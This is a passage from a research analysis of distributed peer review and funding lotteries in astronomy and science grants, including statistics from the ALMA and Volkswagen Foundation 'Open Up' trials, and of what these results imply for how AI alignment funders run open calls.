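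East Asian applicants' rankings improved from the second year of distributed review. Reviewing ten proposals a year may have taught them what a strong proposal looks like, but applicants from Chile did the same reviewing and their rankings did not improve. If reviewing does teach applicants what wins, it could also make their proposals more alike.

In 2025 ALMA asked reviewers to judge one another's comments without knowing who wrote them. They rated 54% as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low quality. The ratings hardly varied with the writer's career stage or expertise in the subject. But an applicant who receives ten reviews has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one low-quality review.

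These comparisons can't isolate the effect of distributed review because ALMA introduced full anonymity at the same time, and astronomers' interests and the observatory's advice to applicants also changed over the years. ALMA cautions that similar overall patterns do not mean the two systems would rank individual proposals identically.

### Would distributed review help novel proposals?

The topic figures are the closest ALMA's data come to measuring novelty, but they measure the breadth of subjects among top-ranked proposals. Carpenter and Corvillón accept that their measures don't capture conceptual novelty or support for emerging and high-risk subfields. A keyword counts as represented if one proposal on that subject reaches the top 15%. With 20 proposals and no bias, the chance of this is about 96%. If bias halved each proposal's chance, it would still be about 79%. The measure could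 therefore miss a fairly strong bias against a few subjects. It would also miss a bias against new ideas within a subject, because one conventional proposal is enough for the subject to count as represented.

Many people expect distributed review to favour bolder work. *An experiment with Distributed Peer Review* (Denecke, 2025) reports that when the Volkswagen Foundation tried it for grants, 70% of those surveyed thought it would select more adventurous proposals. One argument is that a small panel of established scientists may share the same tastes, while a pool of all applicants includes younger people and people with unusual interests.

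ALMA's data give this argument little support. Reviewers agreed on the order of two proposals between 55.7% and 56.9% of the time, whatever their combination of career stages. If students had different tastes from senior scientists, they should have agreed with one another much more than with their seniors. Younger reviewers might still rate the few highly novel proposals more favourably, because a difference limited to those would barely affect average agreement.

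Adding reviewers also doesn't remove a penalty they all share. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, and every reviewer takes 0.2 points off a novel proposal. Averaging cancels much of the random disagreement but none of this deduction. At ALMA's level of agreement, the deduction equals 0.36 standard deviations of the average score with seven reviewers and 0.38 with ten. If the top 15% win and few proposals are novel, a novel proposal's chance falls from 15% to about 8% in both cases. With only one reviewer, it would fall to about 11%, because luck would affect the result more.

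Not holding a meeting could help or hurt unusual proposals. One reviewer's criticism can't turn the others against an odd idea, but a supporter can't win them over either, and the average score may hide that supporter's enthusiasm. An old idea could also pass for a new one because, as Merrifield and Saari note, a reviewer who knows that someone did the same study decades ago can't tell the others.

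Even a clear result for telescopes might not apply to research grants. Telescope proposals are short, and those for the same observatory all request time on similar equipment, which makes them easier to compare. ESO tells reviewers not to worry about technical feasibility because its specialists check this for the leading proposals. Grant reviewers usually have to judge feasibility themselves, and an untested method gives them more to object to. A failed telescope project also wastes much less than a failed grant project, so a reviewer might accept a risky proposal that uses a few hours of observing time but reject one that needs several years of salaries.

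## Does distributed review of grant proposals pick different projects?

In 2024, the Volkswagen Foundation had a panel and the applicants separately judge the same 140 proposals to "Open Up", a programme for the humanities and social sciences, and funded the choices of both. The two sets of winners had three projects in common. But chance could explain most of the difference, and the published results don't show which group chose more novel projects.

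### How "Open Up" compared the two procedures

Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2025) evaluated the trial for the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) in *Applicants as Reviewers*. Stafford (2025), a co-author, gives the detailed figures. Teams of two or three researchers submitted short, anonymous proposals, which went through both procedures.

In the distributed review, 323 applicants each scored four or five proposals on a nine-point scale, and every proposal received nine or ten reviews. The foundation ranked the proposals by a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme scores, and funded the top ten.

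For the panel review, foundation staff first cut the 140 proposals to 70. Eight panellists read these and gave 45 of them at least one of the top three grades. The panel then met, discussed 42 proposals and recommended 11.

| | Applicants | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Written reviews | 1,387 | 140 |
| Total working time | 1,763 hours | 279 hours |
| Duration | 6 weeks | 13–14 weeks |
| Proposals recommended | 10 | 11 |

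The durations come from *The Case for Distributed Peer Review in Research* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025). Distributed review was faster because the reviewers all worked at the same time, but it took more than six times as many hours in total. A typical applicant spent about four hours on reviews, whereas a panellist spent 19.5 hours on reviews and the meeting. The method therefore saves time for the funder and its panellists but takes more of researchers' time overall.

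### Would a second group of applicants have agreed with the first?

Three shared winners is better than chance, since the two groups would have shared 0.8 on average if both had chosen at random (10 × 11 ÷ 140). Nine of the applicants' ten choices made the staff shortlist, and eight reached the panel's discussion. The panel funded three of those eight, whereas it would have funded about two if it had picked 11 of the 42 proposals at random. The applicants therefore largely agreed with the staff and panel on which proposals deserved serious consideration, but agreed with the panel on which of those to fund only slightly more than chance would predict.

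Applicants and panellists seem to have used the criteria in much the same way, so their different selections may not mean that they value different things. The applicants' result was also unstable. The researchers drew 500 new samples from the applicants' reviews and ranked the proposals again each time. On average, only 5.49 of the original ten winners won again. No proposal won in every sample, and 104 of the 140 won in at least one.

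A new group of applicants would probably agree even less, because resampling reuses the same reviews. How much less depends on the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from the proposals themselves. If this share is p, the reliability of an average of n reviews is

np / (1 + (n − 1)p)

Stafford attributes 19% of the variation to the proposals and 9% to differences between reviewers. The abstract of another version of the study, *Applicants as reviewers*, gives nearly the reverse, 9% and 20%. With ten reviews, the reliability would be about 0.7 on Stafford's figures and 0.5 on the abstract's. Stafford's figures seem more plausible because they match the variances listed beside them, and because 19% is close to the single-reviewer reliability of about 0.2 at ALMA.

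If scores follow a bell curve, two separate groups of applicants would agree on about four of their ten winners at a reliability of 0.7, and about three at 0.5. The applicants and the panel agreed on three. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that applicants' tastes differ from a panel's, since most of the difference in their choices could come from chance in who reviewed which proposal.

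More reviews would make the average score more reliable, but each extra review would add less. At a reliability of 0.2 per review, going from 9 reviews to 18 raises the reliability of the average from 0.69 to 0.82. In *Distributed Peer Review*, Stafford argues that no number of reviews would have produced a stable ranking in "Open Up", probably because reviewers apply different standards. One reviewer might care most about the methods and another about the possible impact.

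Some people interviewed for the evaluation suggested that applicants could screen proposals before a panel makes the final choice. Lever for Change's *Lessons from Our First Peer-to-Peer Review* describes a grant competition, 100&Change, that used this approach, and the organisers considered the applicants' screening valid. In "Open Up", such screening could have eliminated some of the panel's winners, because they were scattered across the full range of applicants' scores.

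### Did the applicants choose more daring projects?

The foundation had hoped distributed review would pick different projects. Denecke lists "consensus instead of risk" among the shortcomings of its juries, and most people surveyed before the trial expected distributed review to pick more adventurous proposals.

The closest evidence comes from reviewers' scores for each proposal on several criteria, including originality. Among both applicants and panellists, the originality score had the most influence on the overall grade. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that neither group knowingly penalised originality. But the scores reflect what reviewers thought was original, and a reviewer who likes a proposal may give it high marks for everything.

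The study's abstract and Stafford's slides include no independent rating of how novel or risky the two sets of winners were, and no comparison of their texts. Comparing only the winners would reveal little, because only seven proposals were chosen by the applicants but not the panel, and eight by the panel but not the applicants. The average novelty of these two groups would have to differ by more than a standard deviation for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A better test would measure the novelty of all 140 proposals and check whether the applicants' scores rose or fell with it. This test could detect a correlation as small as about 0.17.

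The researchers also interviewed 20 people, who disagreed about whether distributed review favours daring ideas. Some thought that it does, and that applicants had judged the ideas while the panel had judged the quality of the proposals. But a member of the foundation's staff said that to fund risky projects, "I would maybe advocate and go for the panel meeting". This fits the argument that an unusual idea sometimes needs a supporter who can persuade the rest of a panel. The interviews are weak evidence either way, especially as seven of the ten applicants interviewed had won grants.

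Reviewers reported the lowest and highest scores they had considered for each proposal, and those who had considered a wider range tended to give lower scores. Risky or novel proposals could therefore lose marks if they make reviewers less certain, but the researchers did not test whether novel proposals had this effect. Reviewers' average uncertainty about a proposal also had no statistically significant link with its final rank.

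The foundation repeated the experiment in 2025. RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes to deliver a final decision* reports that submissions rose by 18%, so the extra work does not seem to have put many applicants off. It does not say whether the proposals became bolder. In *A new model moves research in a more democratic direction*, Stafford and Butters say the foundation will evaluate the second round too, which would allow a comparison between years. The Volkswagen Foundation's *Exploring new research spaces* says the programme has since ended, after funding 57 teams from 2021 onwards. The foundation's interim view was that distributed review won't completely replace panels but could suit some types of funding.

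### Trials in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public research funder, first tried distributed review for early-career fellowships on how AI is changing science. Each applicant reviewed eight to ten proposals, and the winners received up to £250,000 for up to two years, according to UKRI's *International fellowships to explore AI's impact on science*.

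The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports that assessment and decision-making took 53–65% less time under distributed review than in typical UKRI calls, saving about three months. Among applicants who answered a survey, 84% said the process had expanded their knowledge of the field and 88% said it had improved their grant writing.

No panel judged the same applications, so the trial can't show whether a panel would have chosen different fellows. The unit's summary covers speed, agreement and applicants' opinions, but not the projects' novelty. Even the time saving comes from a comparison with other calls, which may have differed in size and complexity.

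UKRI is now using the method more widely. UKRI's *Next-generation AI* (2026) sets the rules for a call on making AI systems explainable, and describes the call as a chance to test distributed review on "innovative, risky ideas" from early- and mid-career researchers. Reviewers score each application from 1 to 6, and one of their five criteria is risk and reward. UKRI then sorts the applications into three tiers by rank and may balance the final selection across research areas, regions and types of institution.

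This could produce a broader set of projects, but it would be hard to tell whether the reviewers, the criteria or the balancing was the cause. Reviewers can also see who the applicants are, unlike in "Open Up", so a modest publication record might count against someone with an unusual idea.

The US National Science Foundation's 2013 pilot covered 131 proposals on sensors, according to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020). NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators* lists cutting costs without discouraging highly innovative proposals as one of the pilot's aims. But the pilot used Merrifield and Saari's scheme, in which reviewers predict the group's ranking and earn a bonus for matching it.

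The bonus was at most two places. A reviewer who put a speculative proposal first when the group put it last, but agreed on the order of the other six, would still have moved up one place. Losing one place among 25 to 40 proposals is a small penalty for supporting an unusual idea. The instruction to predict the consensus probably mattered more, because a reviewer who followed it would hide their enthusiasm for such an idea even without a bonus.

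"Open Up" handled this better by asking reviewers for both their own score and a prediction of the average score. A funder could use the two answers to find proposals that reviewers liked more than they expected others to.

*A radical change in peer review*, a summary of the American pilot, reports that the pilot saved time and money and that the reviews seemed about as good as usual. The summary doesn't compare the winning projects with those a panel would have picked.

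The Dutch Research Council (NWO) set up grants of up to €50,000 in 2019 to pilot new ways of assessing research. UKRI and RoRI both mention NWO's use of distributed review, but neither reports what kind of projects won. "Open Up" is therefore the only one of these trials with a direct comparison of the winners.

### Do applicants mark down their rivals?

Applicants usually have only a weak incentive to mark down rivals. A reviewer in "Open Up" read only four or five of the 139 competing proposals, so giving them low scores would barely improve the reviewer's own chances. But a low score could do much more harm to the rival's proposal. If one of ten reviewers gives a 1 instead of a 6, the simple average falls by half a point, which could easily lose a proposal its grant when scores are close.

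Stafford found no sign of strategic scoring in the data, and many reviewers gave rivals the highest grades. However, the slides mention "some evidence of gaming" from the interviews, in which one successful applicant complained that pettiness was built into the process. A few unfair scores would be hard to detect, because honest reviewers also give low ones.

The funders have tried several safeguards. Trimming removes an isolated low score, but it also removes an isolated high one, so a proposal with one enthusiastic supporter gains nothing from that support. At UKRI, moderators look at applications with widely differing scores and can recommend leaving out some reviews. They can also recommend rejecting a reviewer's own application if the reviewer repeatedly gives low scores without justification. The threat of rejection should deter cheating, but it might also discourage honest reviewers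 from giving unpopular opinions. These safeguards may do little harm to novel work, since Wang found that papers with only one enthusiastic supporter did no better than papers chosen at random.

UKRI's main protection is to divide the applications into two pools. Applicants in each pool review only the other pool, so their scores can't affect their own rank within their pool. But if both pools compete for the same money, reviewers could still help their own pool by marking down the other. Rules that UKRI (2026) published for another pilot remove this incentive by also splitting the budget between the pools.

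Splitting the budget can let weaker proposals win over stronger ones. Suppose 100 proposals compete for 20 grants and the funder randomly divides them into two pools with ten grants each. The 20 best proposals will rarely split evenly. On average, one or two of them will miss out because their pool has too many strong proposals, while weaker ones in the other pool win. This works like a small lottery at the funding line, so it should have little effect on the share of novel projects.

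UKRI also avoids having two applicants review each other and doesn't send reviewers applications from their own institution. These rules make collusion harder, but the funders haven't reported comparing rounds with and without them, so it isn't clear how much they help. There is better evidence that people complete their reviews when their own application depends on it. In "Open Up", 13 of the 1,400 expected reviews were missing, because two reviewers were ill and there were five conflicts of interest.

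### Can applicants judge work outside their field?

Applicants, panellists and foundation staff all worried that some reviewers would know too little about the proposals they reviewed. On average, about seven of the ten reviewers of an "Open Up" proposal worked in a matching discipline. Benson Marshall and colleagues found that applicants were as confident in their own expertise as panellists were, though that doesn't mean they were equally expert. Some applicants found the feedback they received superficial.

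In the medical school experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers further from a topic gave higher scores to both novel and conventional work. In "Open Up", however, Stafford found that reviewers from distant disciplines gave about the same scores as reviewers from close ones. The results may differ because the first study measured distance by topic and the second by discipline, and two people in the same discipline can work on very different topics. Proposals for an interdisciplinary call may also be easier for outsiders to follow.

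Distributed review also makes it easier to get many reviews of each proposal. In the UK trial, agreement (the intraclass correlation) rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. Nine reviewers are hard to find through ordinary review. Stafford and Butters mention a major UK funder that sends about ten invitations for every review it receives, so nine reviews would take about 90 invitations per proposal. But if every reviewer takes a point off a very novel proposal, its average score will be a point too low whether it has three reviewers or nine. The proposal may even do worse with nine, because it is less likely to get a set of reviewers who all happen to favour it.

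### Stolen ideas and reviews written by AI

In distributed review, about ten competitors read each proposal, and they may be well placed to copy the idea. People interviewed about "Open Up" were not very worried about this, because the projects were often so unusual. UKRI requires reviewers to keep applications confidential and delete any copies. But copying is hard to prove, and the researchers with the most original ideas have the most to lose. Some might decide not to apply, and surveys of applicants would miss them.

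Applicants with eight reviews to write may also be tempted to have a chatbot write them. UKRI's rules for the explainable AI call ban the use of generative AI in preparing reviews. UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026), published the same month, lets reviewers use generative AI to polish their wording, but not to understand, summarise or evaluate an application, and forbids them from entering any part of the application into the tool. Both sets of rules depend heavily on reviewers' honesty, because AI-written reviews can be hard to recognise.

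If many reviewers broke the rules and used the same AI model, their scores would no longer be independent, and ten reviews of a proposal might contain far fewer than ten separate opinions. If that model tended to underrate unusual ideas, averaging the scores would not correct that bias.

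## What can alignment funders take from these results?

Lotteries and distributed review both need a batch of applications, but much of the money for alignment research is awarded without one. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, roughly three quarters of the year's giving listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which relies partly on estimates. It usually finds grantees through its own research. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, describes staff pitching neglected projects to people who could run them. The results from science funding therefore matter mainly for the smaller sums that funders award through open calls.

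### How do alignment funders run open calls?

In 2025, Open Philanthropy called for proposals in technical safety research, with about $40 million to spend. According to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), applicants first sent 300 words, and staff asked the promising ones for more detail. Staff usually decided on small grants after a short video call and took longer over large ones. Grants ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. *Request for Proposals* listed 21 research areas and acknowledged that the list favoured subjects the evaluators knew. It also set a high bar for a few topics, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and encouraged applicants to choose other topics if they could. This policy openly favours familiar work, though staff may have expected many weak proposals on those topics.

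The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the Alignment Project with a coalition of companies, charities and public funders. Its *Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked for a problem statement of up to 500 words, a list of deliverables and a budget. The institute judged these on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Applicants gave their names and their five most relevant earlier outputs. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with an adviser before a separate panel assessed them. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applied, 101 were shortlisted and 60 won funding. The institute has since written on its page for *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

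The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn through the S-process. Evaluators called recommenders estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each project. Tallinn makes similar estimates for the recommenders to set how far he defers to each, and software works out the grants. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34 million for 88 projects. Applicants are guaranteed a place in a round only if they first win a Speculation Grant. About 40 people share a budget of around $20 million for these grants, and each can approve grants alone.

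The Long-Term Future Fund gave small grants to individuals and new projects. *Closing the LTFF* announces that the fund's managers are winding it up, and explains that it relied on people who worked mainly on AI safety and spent only a minority of their time on grants. Much of the remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that also uses the S-process. The fund's figures below come from *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*.

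| Programme | Applications | Funded | Size of grants | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Over 800 | 60 | About £450,000 on average | Expert reviewers and a board |
| SFF, 2025 | About 120 in the main round | 88 | About $16,000 to $2 million | Twelve recommenders and the funder |
| Long-Term Future Fund, March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | About $35,000 on average | Part-time fund managers |

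The published rules of the Alignment Project and SFF include neither a lottery nor review by applicants. The closest example is UK Research and Innovation's call on explainable AI, which uses distributed review. The agency also belongs to the Alignment Project's coalition, so the other members could learn from its experience.

### Do the science results carry over?

Alignment calls attract enough applicants for a draw. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and charities set up, chose one group of grantees from over 100 proposals. A draw also needs a deadline, but some funders decide on applications as they arrive. *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round* (Linch, calebp and Habryka, 2024) explains that the Long-Term Future Fund did this for a while before trying deadlines again in 2025.

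The Alignment Project rejected about 87% of its applicants at the first stage, for which the timetable allowed one week. This rejection rate was slightly higher than the rates before the draws in New Zealand, Germany and Austria, where reviewers and staff screened applications. A lottery among the 101 shortlisted proposals would have come too late to help most unusual ideas. A funder with this kind of process would do better to hold a small draw among the sound statements that narrowly miss the shortlist, and send the winners on to full review.

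A lottery for whole grants doesn't suit SFF's main round. About 120 proposals reached that round in 2025 and at least 88 of them received some money, so the recommenders mostly decided how much to give each project. If SFF turns away unusual projects, it probably does so earlier, when applicants ask for a Speculation Grant.

Grant size matters because a draw sometimes funds a poor project. The science lotteries that decided the most awards mostly gave small grants, from £10,000 in Britain to €175,000 in Austria. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants were in this range. The Alignment Project's average grant was more than twice the Austrian maximum. SFF often pays for whole organisations, which may have to lay off staff if they lose a draw.

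Alignment researchers also seem to disagree more deeply about what good work is. SFF's 2025 recommenders worked in three groups, called tracks, and 33 of the 88 projects received money from only one track. SFF also created an artificial recommender by averaging everyone's estimates, and 57 projects received nothing from it. These figures exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because the artificial recommender controlled only about a tenth of the money and the S-process gives a project less if others have already funded it.

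Disagreement among assessors strengthens the case for a lottery only if they agree on which projects are sound but disagree about which of those matter most. Their ranking then contains little information, so replacing it with a random draw loses little. If they disagree about whether a piece of theoretical work is sound at all, they also can't agree on what belongs in the fundable pool, and the screening becomes as arbitrary as the ranking.

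None of the studies of whether reviewers penalise novelty covered alignment funders, so the size of any penalty in this field is unknown. It would also depend on what counts as novel. For example, the Alignment Project funded the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues to apply the economics of incentives and information to AI systems, which is unusual within alignment but builds on established economics. The applicants are professors at Yale and MIT, so their success is weak evidence of how an equally unusual idea from an unknown researcher would fare. At the European Research Council, a record of novel research seemed to hurt unknown applicants most.

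### Champions, and projects that could do harm

SFF already uses something close to a champion rule, because one enthusiastic recommender can direct money to a project that the others would leave out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, received $1.6 million in 2025, almost all of it from one track. Lightcone Commons works similarly. Its evaluators each submit their own order of priority, and none of them can block a grant that someone else wants to make (Habryka, 2026).

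This clearly changes which projects win, but a project that divides evaluators need not be novel. The institute, for example, is long established. The most relevant evidence on quality is Wang's study of machine learning, the field closest to alignment, where support from a lone enthusiast predicted quality no better than chance. SFF's recommenders might do better, because they have limited budgets and can discuss projects with one another. The study did not measure novelty, but it is still a fairly good reason not to expect lone enthusiasts to find good projects that others overlook.

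A champion rule is also risky when a project could do harm. Most failed science projects waste only money and time, but some alignment projects might speed up the development of dangerous systems or produce methods that can be misused. Open Philanthropy's call, for instance, invited new ways of making AI agents do things their developers had tried to prevent. Safety researchers need such methods, but attackers could use them too.

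Suppose 12 evaluators each have a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. If any one of them can fund it, the chance that somebody does is

1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

If it needs approval from two of three assessors instead, the chance is about 0.7%. The real gap is smaller because assessors share information and blind spots, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, a funder that uses champions should probably let other assessors stop a grant on safety grounds.

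Objectors should have to name a specific danger, or the veto will turn into a demand for consensus. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, someone who helped build the S-process complains that SFF has become "risk averse and opinionated" about which grants it allows. The example given is a ban on applicants who appear to advocate violence, even if only in a fictional character's joke.

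A lottery needs the same safeguard. Reviewers who rank proposals can give a worrying one a low rank, but in a draw it has the same chance as any other proposal in the pool. Screening before the draw should therefore be lenient about how promising a project looks and strict about the harm it could do.

### What if applications cost almost nothing to write?

An alignment proposal can be unlike anything published because nobody has thought of it before, or because it makes no sense. AI tools make the second kind cheap to produce, and a lottery rewards people for submitting more of them. Suppose the screening passes half of serious proposals and a fifth of hollow ones:

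| Serious proposals | Hollow proposals | Fundable pool | Serious share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 70 | 71% |
| 100 | 400 | 130 | 38% |

In the last case, most of the grants drawn by lottery would go to hollow proposals. A panel that ranked the pool would have to read far more, but it would fund fewer hollow proposals, because a proposal can pass a yes-or-no check without ranking near the top.

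Applications are already rising. In a reply to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by one of SFF's 2026 recommenders, the organiser said there were about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a "huge torrent of applications" and a process that was breaking down. Neither the organiser nor Mowshowitz attributes the increase to AI-written applications, and more money and interest in the field could explain it.

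The recommender thinks SFF's long form deters people with promising projects, while the organiser fears that a shorter one would attract careless applications. AI weakens the organiser's argument, because someone with a chatbot can fill in a long form almost as easily as a short one. The long form then deters mainly people who write their own answers. Long applications also encourage evaluators to use AI summaries. The recommender relied on these and doubts having read even one application in full. If evaluators use the same model and it summarises unusual ideas poorly, all their judgements could be affected, as with AI-written reviews.

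A funder that runs a lottery could limit each person to one application and interview the winners before paying them. Ten minutes of questions should reveal whether they understand their own proposals. The funder could also ask applicants what the project would find out within six months and which result would show that the idea was wrong. A proposal with little substance can still answer these questions, but assessors can check a concrete answer more easily than a grand claim.

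Screening followed by a draw is workable and most applicants accept it, but the case that it funds more novel work still rests on arithmetic, not on a reliable trial. None of the science lotteries shows how such a scheme would cope with large numbers of applications that take little effort to write.

### Is there time for exploration to pay off?

Open Philanthropy argued in 2025 that funders should prepare for AI that could automate most knowledge work within a few years, and noted that such systems could also do AI research. If this happens, slow exploratory projects might finish too late to matter.

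Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that human-led alignment research stops being useful, either because AI does it better or because developers have already built the systems it was meant to make safe. A one-year project has a 70% chance of finishing in time, and a three-year project has a 34% chance (0.7³). The longer project would need to be about twice as valuable to be equally worth funding.

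Funders still have reason to support unfamiliar work. Open Philanthropy also expects many current safety techniques to fail once AI becomes much more capable than people. If so, a portfolio made up entirely of those techniques could be worth very little. An early exploratory result might become more valuable, because AI researchers could develop it quickly once somebody had shown it was promising.

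Short forecasts do favour small seed grants that last 6 to 12 months and allow for failure. The best evidence for such grants comes from Austria's 1000 Ideas scheme, where many applicants said the call had prompted an entirely new idea. This is a stronger sign that a scheme can change what researchers propose than any lottery alone has produced, though the winners' later papers were not clearly more novel.

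Speed also matters more under these assumptions. According to the SFF recommender, applicants wait five months for a decision. With a 30% annual risk, that delay removes about 14% of a project's expected value. In the Volkswagen Foundation's trial, distributed review took less than half as long as the panel. An alignment funder therefore has better evidence for using distributed review to save time than for using it to fund more novel work.

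### Would anonymous or distributed review help?

Anonymous first-stage review would stop assessors from relying on reputation, which may matter a great deal in AI alignment, where evaluators often know the applicants. Experience in Austria and at ALMA suggests that anonymous review helps less established applicants somewhat.

Hiding applicants' names doesn't stop reviewers from marking down unusual ideas, as the blinded experiment by Boudreau and colleagues suggests. Anonymity is also harder to maintain in a small field, because some alignment researchers discuss their ideas publicly before applying, and a reviewer might recognise a research programme from its first paragraph. The funder also needs names for its safety and legal checks, so it can hide them only at first. Anonymous review is easy to try, but it seems more likely to help unknown applicants than unusual ideas.

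Distributed review would give each proposal more readers. In SFF's 2026 round, each recommender had to form opinions on at least 50 of the roughly 200 proposals, so 12 recommenders would produce at least 600 judgements. If the 200 applicants each reviewed ten proposals, they would produce 2,000.

Collecting more judgements doesn't necessarily help novel proposals. If most applicants work on one popular approach and consider it the most important, their average scores will favour it. The Alignment Project attracted applicants from mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Many of them may know little about earlier alignment research and could mistake an old idea for a new one. Under distributed peer review, applicants would also read one another's unpublished methods, some of which might help attackers.

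A funder that tries distributed review should at least ask for reviewers' own opinions and offer no bonus for agreeing with the majority. Reviewers could rate a proposal's novelty separately from how much they want it funded. The funder would then know whether reviewers penalised novelty, which the published trials don't show.

### The case for telling experts to look for novelty

A funder that wants more novel work could tell its grantmakers to find it. Unlike a lottery, grantmakers can favour novel projects and avoid choosing a set of grants that might all fail together. They can also approach people who would never have applied.

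Some funders already work like this. At ARIA, a British government agency in the Alignment Project's coalition, outside experts score parts of a proposal, and a programme director considers the scores before deciding (ARIA, 2024). One person who believes in an idea can therefore support it despite lukewarm reviews. *Our grantmaking process* compares the ARM Fund's approach to that of a venture capital firm that expects a few successes to make up for many failures. The fund also values grants for what they teach funders about new areas. One example it gives is its team's early support for Robert Miles's AI safety videos, when other funders were sceptical of such work.

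*Closing the LTFF* adds that evaluators' limited time is not the main obstacle to spending large sums well. Its author, one of the fund's managers, thinks the field most needs to get better at noticing important things that others underrate. If that is right, a procedure that mainly saves evaluators' time addresses the wrong problem. But a lottery can also fund ideas that nobody has noticed, so the argument doesn't rule out lotteries.

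The evidence on whether instructions work is mixed. Austria's jury had such instructions and may have favoured risky projects, but the European Research Council's panels also had them and still penalised applicants with novel records.

Even experts willing to back unusual projects can be constrained by the charity that hosts their fund. The manager who wrote *Closing the LTFF* found that many of the most exciting grants carried legal or reputational risks for the charity, and gradually adjusted to what it could handle. The same few people also evaluate grants for several alignment funders. Mowshowitz, for example, works for both SFF and Lightcone Commons, and some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers are moving to Lightcone Commons. If these evaluators share a blind spot, every funder may overlook the same unusual projects.

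If a funder only wants more novel research, the best first step is probably to reserve some places for it and let experts fill them. This raises the share of funded research that is novel, as long as the experts can recognise novelty. A small lottery alongside these places is useful because it shows what random selection would produce. If the experts' choices are no more novel than those picked by lottery, the instructions to choose novel work aren't working.

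### One round with 120 applications

Consider a fund with 120 applications and 20 seed grants. It could award 12 by panel and 8 by draw:

1. Before the call opens, the funder publishes the procedure and writes down how it will measure novelty.
2. Applicants send two anonymous pages. Three assessors decide whether each plan is sound enough to teach something within a year, and a proposal needs two approvals.
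3. A separate safety check removes dangerous projects. Suppose 60 proposals pass both checks.
4. The panel scores all 60 and chooses 12.
5. The funder puts the other 48 in random order and takes the first eight, so each has a one in six chance.
6. The funder then learns the winners' names, checks for conflicts of interest and interviews them. If one of the drawn winners fails, the next proposal on the random list takes its place.

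Suppose 20% of the panel's choices are novel, compared with 40% of the remaining pool. The round would then fund an average of 5.6 novel projects (12 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.4). If the panel had chosen all 20 projects and 20% were still novel, it would have funded four.

The funder can learn from the round only if it keeps good records:

- every application, including those that failed the first check
- each assessor's votes, with separate answers on soundness and safety
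- the panel's scores for the whole pool, which it must complete before the draw
- the pool and its random order
- novelty ratings for all 120 applications from people who don't know the results
- applicants' answers on whether the draw affected what they proposed
- later results for losers as well as winners, including whether the losers found money elsewhere

Bendiscioli and colleagues similarly argue that trying something new counts as an experiment only if the funder has set up a way to learn from it. Missing records of losing applicants may also explain the implausible lottery results in Austria's evaluation.

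### Why one round proves little

Even if the true novel shares are 20% and 40%, chance could easily hide the difference in one round. In about one round in five, the panel's 12 winners would look at least as novel as the eight drawn ones. The number of grants needed in each group is roughly

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two novel shares and p is their average. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With shares of 20% and 40%, n is about 82. The funder would need about nine rounds with 12 panel grants and 8 drawn grants in each.

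Mistakes in rating novelty increase the number of grants the funder needs. If raters misclassify 15% of novel proposals as conventional and 15% of conventional proposals as novel, the shares appear to be 29% and 43%, and the funder needs about 184 grants in each group.

*Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) estimates the size of an example trial that compares a lottery with committee decisions at a British health research programme and measures the benefit to patients. To have a 90% chance of detecting a moderate improvement of 0.4 standard deviations, the trial would need 132 funded studies in each group. With a 20% success rate, that means 1,320 applications, which would take more than seven years to collect. The final results would arrive about 17 years after the start. An alignment funder that expects transformative AI within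 a few years can't wait for a trial like this.

Novelty is easier to study than project results because raters can judge it as soon as applications arrive. Stafford and colleagues point out that a call with 100 applications and a 10% success rate provides 100 proposals to rate for novelty but only ten funded projects to follow. They also suggest "shadow experiments", in which a funder makes its decisions as usual and calculates what would have happened under a lottery. For novelty, that calculation needs only the share of applications in the pool that are novel, so the funder can work out a lottery's average effect without holding one.

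In the example, the funder would need about five rounds rather than nine if it compared the panel's 12 choices with all 48 proposals left in the pool instead of only the eight drawn ones. It could learn faster still by having the panel score all 120 applications and comparing those scores with the blind novelty ratings. One round would then give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.25 in either direction, and three rounds would give the same chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.15.

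A shadow experiment can't detect an application effect, because applicants respond to the rules they expect. To detect one, a funder could set up two equal funding pots, one with a draw and one without, and randomly assign each institution to one of them. The Alignment Project's 800 applications came from 466 institutions, so few would share an institution. With 82 or more applications in each group, the funder would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the draw doubled the share of novel applications from 20% to 40%. Detecting a smaller effect would take far more applications, and researchers who disliked their assigned procedure might apply elsewhere.

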